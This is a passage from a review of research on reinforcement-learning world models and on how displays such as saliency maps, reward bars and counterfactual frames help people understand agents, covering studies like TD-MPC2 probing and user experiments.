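Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this on the cart task with a planner that used the real simulator as its model. They left the state unencoded and added random errors to the simulator's predictions. The probes still had an $R^2$ of 1, but both LRC and reward fell. Likewise, Zhang's accurate probes of the ball in DIAMOND's model of Pong don't rule out rollouts in which a paddle disappears.

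LRC can also be misleading. When the researchers made the simulator's predictions exact and added small errors to the encoding, LRC collapsed, although reward could stay high. The errors grew over the rollout, but the planner could correct its course because it received a new observation before every action. A low LRC therefore shows that the long forecast doesn't match later observations, but not whether the encoder or the dynamics caused the mismatch.

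### Planning without reward, value or policy networks

TD-MPC2 normally plans only 3 steps ahead. Its policy network suggests actions, and its value network estimates the reward beyond the third step. These networks could make up for poor long-range forecasts, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed them and the reward-prediction network, then froze the rest of the model. A new planner tried many action sequences in the frozen model. A probe converted each predicted latent state into physical quantities, and the planner chose the sequence whose predicted quantities stayed closest to the goal.

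With exact inputs and a long enough planning horizon, this planner scored about 900 in the pendulum and cart tasks, the same as the complete agent. With images, it scored only about 550 and 400, respectively. Both versions solved the arm task, where planning one step ahead is enough. This supports the view that the removed networks had been compensating for inaccurate predictions.

However, some of the loss could come from the probe, because the researchers trained it on latent states from real observations. Predicted states can drift away from those, as MuZero's did in MountainCar.

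The researchers also analysed a single large TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks with exact inputs. Across tasks, reward and LRC after 30 steps had a correlation of −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On most of the walking tasks, the model earned nearly perfect rewards with an LRC close to zero. LRC was generally lower for bodies with more moving parts. Because the correlation compares different tasks, it doesn't show whether a more accurate model would earn more reward on any one of them.

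### Image prediction and reward

An earlier study from Google seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) compared a model that predicted only rewards with four that also predicted images. A planner used each model to choose actions in seven simulated control tasks, with no policy or value network. When the models learned from scratch, the reward-only model scored 102 in the cheetah task, while the best image-predicting model scored 447. The reward-only model also did worse than most of the others in the remaining tasks, though it was not always the worst.

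The reward-only model was much smaller than the others, but size can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, the researchers used the same network throughout, always gave it the full image as input, and changed only how much of the image it had to predict. Agents generally scored higher when the network had to predict more pixels.

Babaeizadeh and colleagues then shrank two of the image-predicting designs by various amounts. For each design, lower image error went with higher scores in four of the seven tasks, with correlations between error and score of −0.72 to −0.96. In the other tasks, the relation was weak or absent. Reward prediction was a much poorer guide to scores, and in 10 of 14 comparisons, agents with less accurate reward predictions tended to score higher.

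They attribute this partly to exploration. A model that fits its existing data closely may keep the planner in familiar places, while some errors may lead it to try something better. When every model trained on the same fixed recordings, more accurate reward predictions generally did go with higher scores. Even with a perfect model, the real simulator, the planner scored only 85 in the arm task, where it scored over 700 with several learned models. It planned only a short way ahead, so its simulated paths often ended before reaching the reward.

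These findings are mostly compatible with the newer ones. Babaeizadeh and colleagues asked whether learning to predict images helps an agent. It can help by making the latent state more informative, even if long rollouts go wrong. Their agents also had no policy or value network to compensate for the model's errors, and removing those networks from TD-MPC2 likewise made reward depend much more on accurate forecasts. Finally, they compared different models on the same task, whereas the correlation of −0.11 comes from one model's results on different tasks.

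TD-MPC2 earns high rewards from images without predicting them. This would conflict with the Google study if that study were taken as a general rule that lower image error means a better agent. Babaeizadeh and Erhan (2021) come close to stating this rule in *Evaluating Design Trade-offs in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where they call image prediction "a key ingredient in training successful visual MBRL agents" (MBRL means reinforcement learning with a world model). The original paper is more careful and leaves agents with policies and value functions to later work.

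The usefulness of average pixel error also depends on the task. It is a reasonable measure of how well a model predicts movement in most of the Google tasks, where the robot's body fills much of the image, but not in Pong. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) reports that redrawing the full image may help only when the environment is fairly simple to model. With distracting backgrounds, it sometimes prevented learning altogether. Redrawing only the parts relevant to the task was enough in an experiment with rare rewards, which fits the improvement from the ball loss.

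### Objects that leave the view

Comparing frames may also miss errors about things that are temporarily out of sight. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) presents a test for such errors. In one example, a cat on the floor is about to jump onto a bed. The camera turns away and then back, and by then the cat should be on the bed.

The researchers tested 23 video generators on 9,600 videos. The object left the view and returned clearly enough to judge in only 2,073 of them. A separate AI model answered yes-or-no questions about each video, and the researchers checked its scores against human judgements. Objects tended to return in the same state as when they left, as if the event had paused while the camera was turned away. Changes such as folding or tipping over were harder for the generators than changes of position.

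A model could produce good pictures and often bring the object back, yet still show it in the wrong state. Gen3C brought the object back in 73% of its videos but scored only 0.64 out of 1 for the object's state. In one family of generators, increasing the size from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters produced returns that could be judged more often, but lowered the state score from 0.66 to 0.62.

These systems are general video models without policies trained to earn reward, and many take a text prompt or a camera path instead of an agent's actions. We therefore can't infer from these results how often the world model of an agent such as Dreamer 4 makes the same mistake. At least one agent, in Azar and colleagues' much simpler five-room world, did keep track of a moving object while it was out of view.

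## What people learn from these displays

An accurate display can still mislead viewers or give them nothing they can use. To measure how much viewers learn, researchers ask them to spot a flawed agent, describe an agent's strategy or predict its next action. They also ask viewers how well informed they feel. Results on these measures often differ, so a good result on one is only weak evidence of a good result on another.

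### Spotting a flawed agent

Greydanus and colleagues used the hint-pixel agents for a test with a known answer. They showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, one that relied on the hints and a control agent given random hints, and then showed the same videos with saliency maps. After each pair of videos, they asked the students which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
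|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that relied on hint pixels | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Without the maps, 67.7% of the students named the ball as the flawed agent's main source of information; with them, the same percentage identified the hint pixels.

The improvement amounts to seven more students choosing correctly. Every student saw the plain videos first, so part of the improvement could come from watching the agents a second time. A heat map would probably help less with an agent that relies on the right objects but responds to them badly.

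Olson and colleagues used a subtler flaw, the Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. Their counterfactual frames helped people pick out the faulty agent, and 18 of 30 people also named what it couldn't see. Nobody had named it after watching the videos, and a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time.

Another 30 people saw real frames instead. For each scene, the researchers searched 25 million steps of recorded play for the most similar moment when the agent acted differently. The number who picked out the faulty agent fell from 19 to 14, although a drop this size could be due to chance. The real frames often differed from the original scene in several ways, and in one example the ship had moved, which hid the flaw. For this task, slightly unrealistic frames with few changes were more useful than real frames with many.

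Besides the generated frames, participants saw the changed pixels highlighted and, before their final answer, a chart of the objects they thought each agent reacted to, so the frames don't account for the results on their own. One participant said the chart had influenced them the most.

### Describing a strategy and predicting the next move

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with reward bars, which divide a Q-value among different kinds of future reward:

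$$Q(o,a) = \sum_c Q_c(o,a)$$

Suppose attacking an enemy fort has a Q-value of 90. The bars might show +120 for destroying the fort and −30 for later damage to friendly forts.

The 124 participants had never taken a course in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one quarter of the map each turn. One group saw only the game, and the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw its choice and their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

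People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw only the game (p = 0.005). Everyone who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did significantly better than everyone who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was inconclusive (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also exposed a flaw in the agent's estimates. Even when it attacked enemies, it predicted heavy losses from damaging its friends, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, such a split would occur less than 1% of the time. The maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, but the evidence is weaker. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen maps, compared with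 about half of all participants.

Neither display reliably helped people predict the agent's next target. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation and didn't improve over the session. At one decision, 77% of participants were wrong, mostly because they expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened its friends. At three other decisions, the group with both displays did worst and the group with neither did best. People with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. Some of them had tried to consider everything they had seen, while people who saw only the game could use a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy".

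The prediction task was demanding because participants predicted each decision before seeing its explanation, so the displays could help only if people applied what they had learned from earlier decisions. Still, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) also found saliency maps no better than plain screenshots for predicting the behaviour of a Pac-Man agent.

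Other displays have produced more encouraging results. *RACCER* (2023) tested counterfactual states, and people who had seen them predicted agents' actions with 76% accuracy.

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) tested a graph in which arrows connect the numbers of different units in a strategy game. An arrow might show, for example, that more barracks lead to more soldiers. Eight experienced players predicted what would happen in the game a few steps later. All eight answers were correct with the graph, compared with four of eight without it, even though players without the graph could look back at earlier moments and see how much each feature of the game had contributed. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory, since eight answers per condition are too few for a firm conclusion.

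### Selected clips with and without heat maps

In most of these studies, researchers also had to decide which moments of play to show. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested how much this choice matters compared with adding a saliency map in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One had the normal reward, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts.

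The 133 participants watched short clips of each agent. Some saw random moments, while others saw moments when the agent's Q-values differed widely between actions, chosen so that the clips weren't too alike. About half of each group also saw LRP saliency maps overlaid in green on the game. Participants selected the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, then compared the agents in pairs and chose the one they would rather have play for them. The satisfaction ratings in the table refer to the object task.

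| Clips | Object score | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random, with maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Selected | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Selected, with maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Selecting the clips instead of showing random ones significantly raised the object score, both with and without maps. Adding maps did not significantly improve results in either task, and when the clips were random, the object score was lower with maps than without.

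The maps may have helped people write better descriptions. Among people who saw selected clips, descriptions scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). People with maps more often recognised that the agents relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man. The selected clips were better at revealing an agent's goal, such as eating power pills.

In a shorter version of the paper, Huber and colleagues report that most participants didn't mention the heat maps when they explained their answers. They suggest that the maps are hard to follow in a video, and that people don't know what to conclude from them. One participant couldn't decide whether it was better for an agent to "look" around the board or focus on a small area.

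A follow-up study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the maps with reward bars because the maps had been disappointing.

### The outcome of another action

Reward bars show how much reward an agent expects from each action, but not what would happen after it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) added videos that show this. In a motorway simulator, a red outline separates from the agent's car to show where the car would go if the agent took its second-choice action and then followed its policy for several steps. The simulator generates both paths, so this display avoids the errors of a learned world model.

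A single different action often changes little because the agent soon returns to its original course, so the researchers had to choose moments when the two paths ended in states with very different values.

Participants had to work out each agent's priorities, such as whether it gave more weight to speed or to changing lanes. In one study, 115 people each saw one kind of display, while in another, 49 people tried three kinds.

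| Display | Correct answers, 115 people | Correct answers, 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | – |
| Outcome videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Outcome videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than any other display in both studies. Participants who tried all three displays always saw it last, so practice may have helped them, but practice can't explain the result for people who saw only one display. Amitai and colleagues describe the results for outcome videos and reward bars alone as better than random. That is puzzling, because people chose between two priorities, so guessing should be right half the time, and only the combination clearly exceeds that level.

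### The scene the agent expected

Sometimes a user already knows what the agent should have done and wants to know what stopped it. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, try to answer this by drawing the scene in which the agent would have preferred the other action. They add a reverse world model to DreamerV3, which already has a forward one. If $z_t$ is the current latent state and $a'$ the action the user wanted, the explanation takes three steps:

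1. The forward model predicts what would follow from the user's action, $z'_{t+1} \sim P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a')$.
2. The reverse model works back from this outcome to a scene that could have preceded it, $z'_t \sim P(z_t \mid z'_{t+1}, a')$.
3. A decoder draws $z'_t$ as an image.

If a robot fails to use a stove because someone has moved it, the image should show the stove in its old place, so the user can move it back without retraining the robot. The reverse model learns from the same recordings as the forward model, but in reverse order and without the rewards. It learns to predict the previous frame from the current frame and the action that led to it.

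Singh and colleagues tested the images on 70 people, using a version of Crafter in which an agent makes coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. They trained four agents, each in a kitchen that never changed, then removed, moved or blocked an object so that the agent failed. All participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot, showing what the agent had expected. To explain the failure, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

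| Change to the kitchen | Correct with images | Correct without images |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The difference was significant in every scenario. People with the images also reported less mental effort and took about as long as the others (3.55 minutes per scenario, compared with 3.68).

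This is strong evidence that the images helped people find out what had changed, but weaker evidence for the reverse model itself. Because each agent had trained in a single kitchen, the images would largely have shown how that kitchen used to look. A saved picture from training might have worked just as well, but the comparison group didn't get one.

The reverse model also generates its scene without using the policy. The scene is one that tended to come before a given outcome in the recordings, where the agent presumably chose that action. As with the counterfactual frames for Atari games, one would have to show the agent the generated scene to confirm that it would choose that action there. The study also didn't show participants the forward model's predictions or ask them to predict the agent's next action.

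### Impossible futures in an agent's search

Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, showed people an agent's forecasts. Their agent plays a strategy game built in StarCraft II and uses a learned model to search two turns (one minute of play) ahead. The model predicts readable quantities, such as the number of troops and the health of each base, so the interface can draw a predicted state without a decoder.

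Five developers of the system spent about four hours looking for errors. They focused on lost games and on moments when the agent's estimated chance of winning suddenly fell or varied widely between actions. They found a base that regained health, which the rules forbid, and troops whose owner had no building that could produce them. In another case, the agent's base was almost certainly destroyed, but the search continued and gave the agent some chance of winning.

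The developers then wrote a script to look for bases that regained health. It found the error shortly before the defeat in four of six lost games. Predicted states have a practical advantage over heat maps, because a person can turn a visible rule violation into an automatic check. However, the study had no comparison group, and the participants knew the system unusually well. People who know less about the rules might miss the same errors.

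### Feeling informed

People's opinions of a display are a poor guide to how much it helps them. All 60 participants in the study by Olson and colleagues said the explanations were useful, including the group that saw real frames, which became no better at identifying the faulty agent.

Among the 115 people in the motorway study, those who saw only clips gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, and the fewest correct answers. Neither satisfaction nor confidence differed significantly between the groups. Of the 49 people who tried three displays, 26 ranked the combination last and one called it "too confusing", although people gave the most correct answers with it.

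In the coffee study, satisfaction and accuracy rose together. The images also significantly increased trust, which may not be desirable because the agents they explained failed in every scenario. However, the questionnaire referred to "the tool", so some participants may have been rating the error reports rather than the agent.
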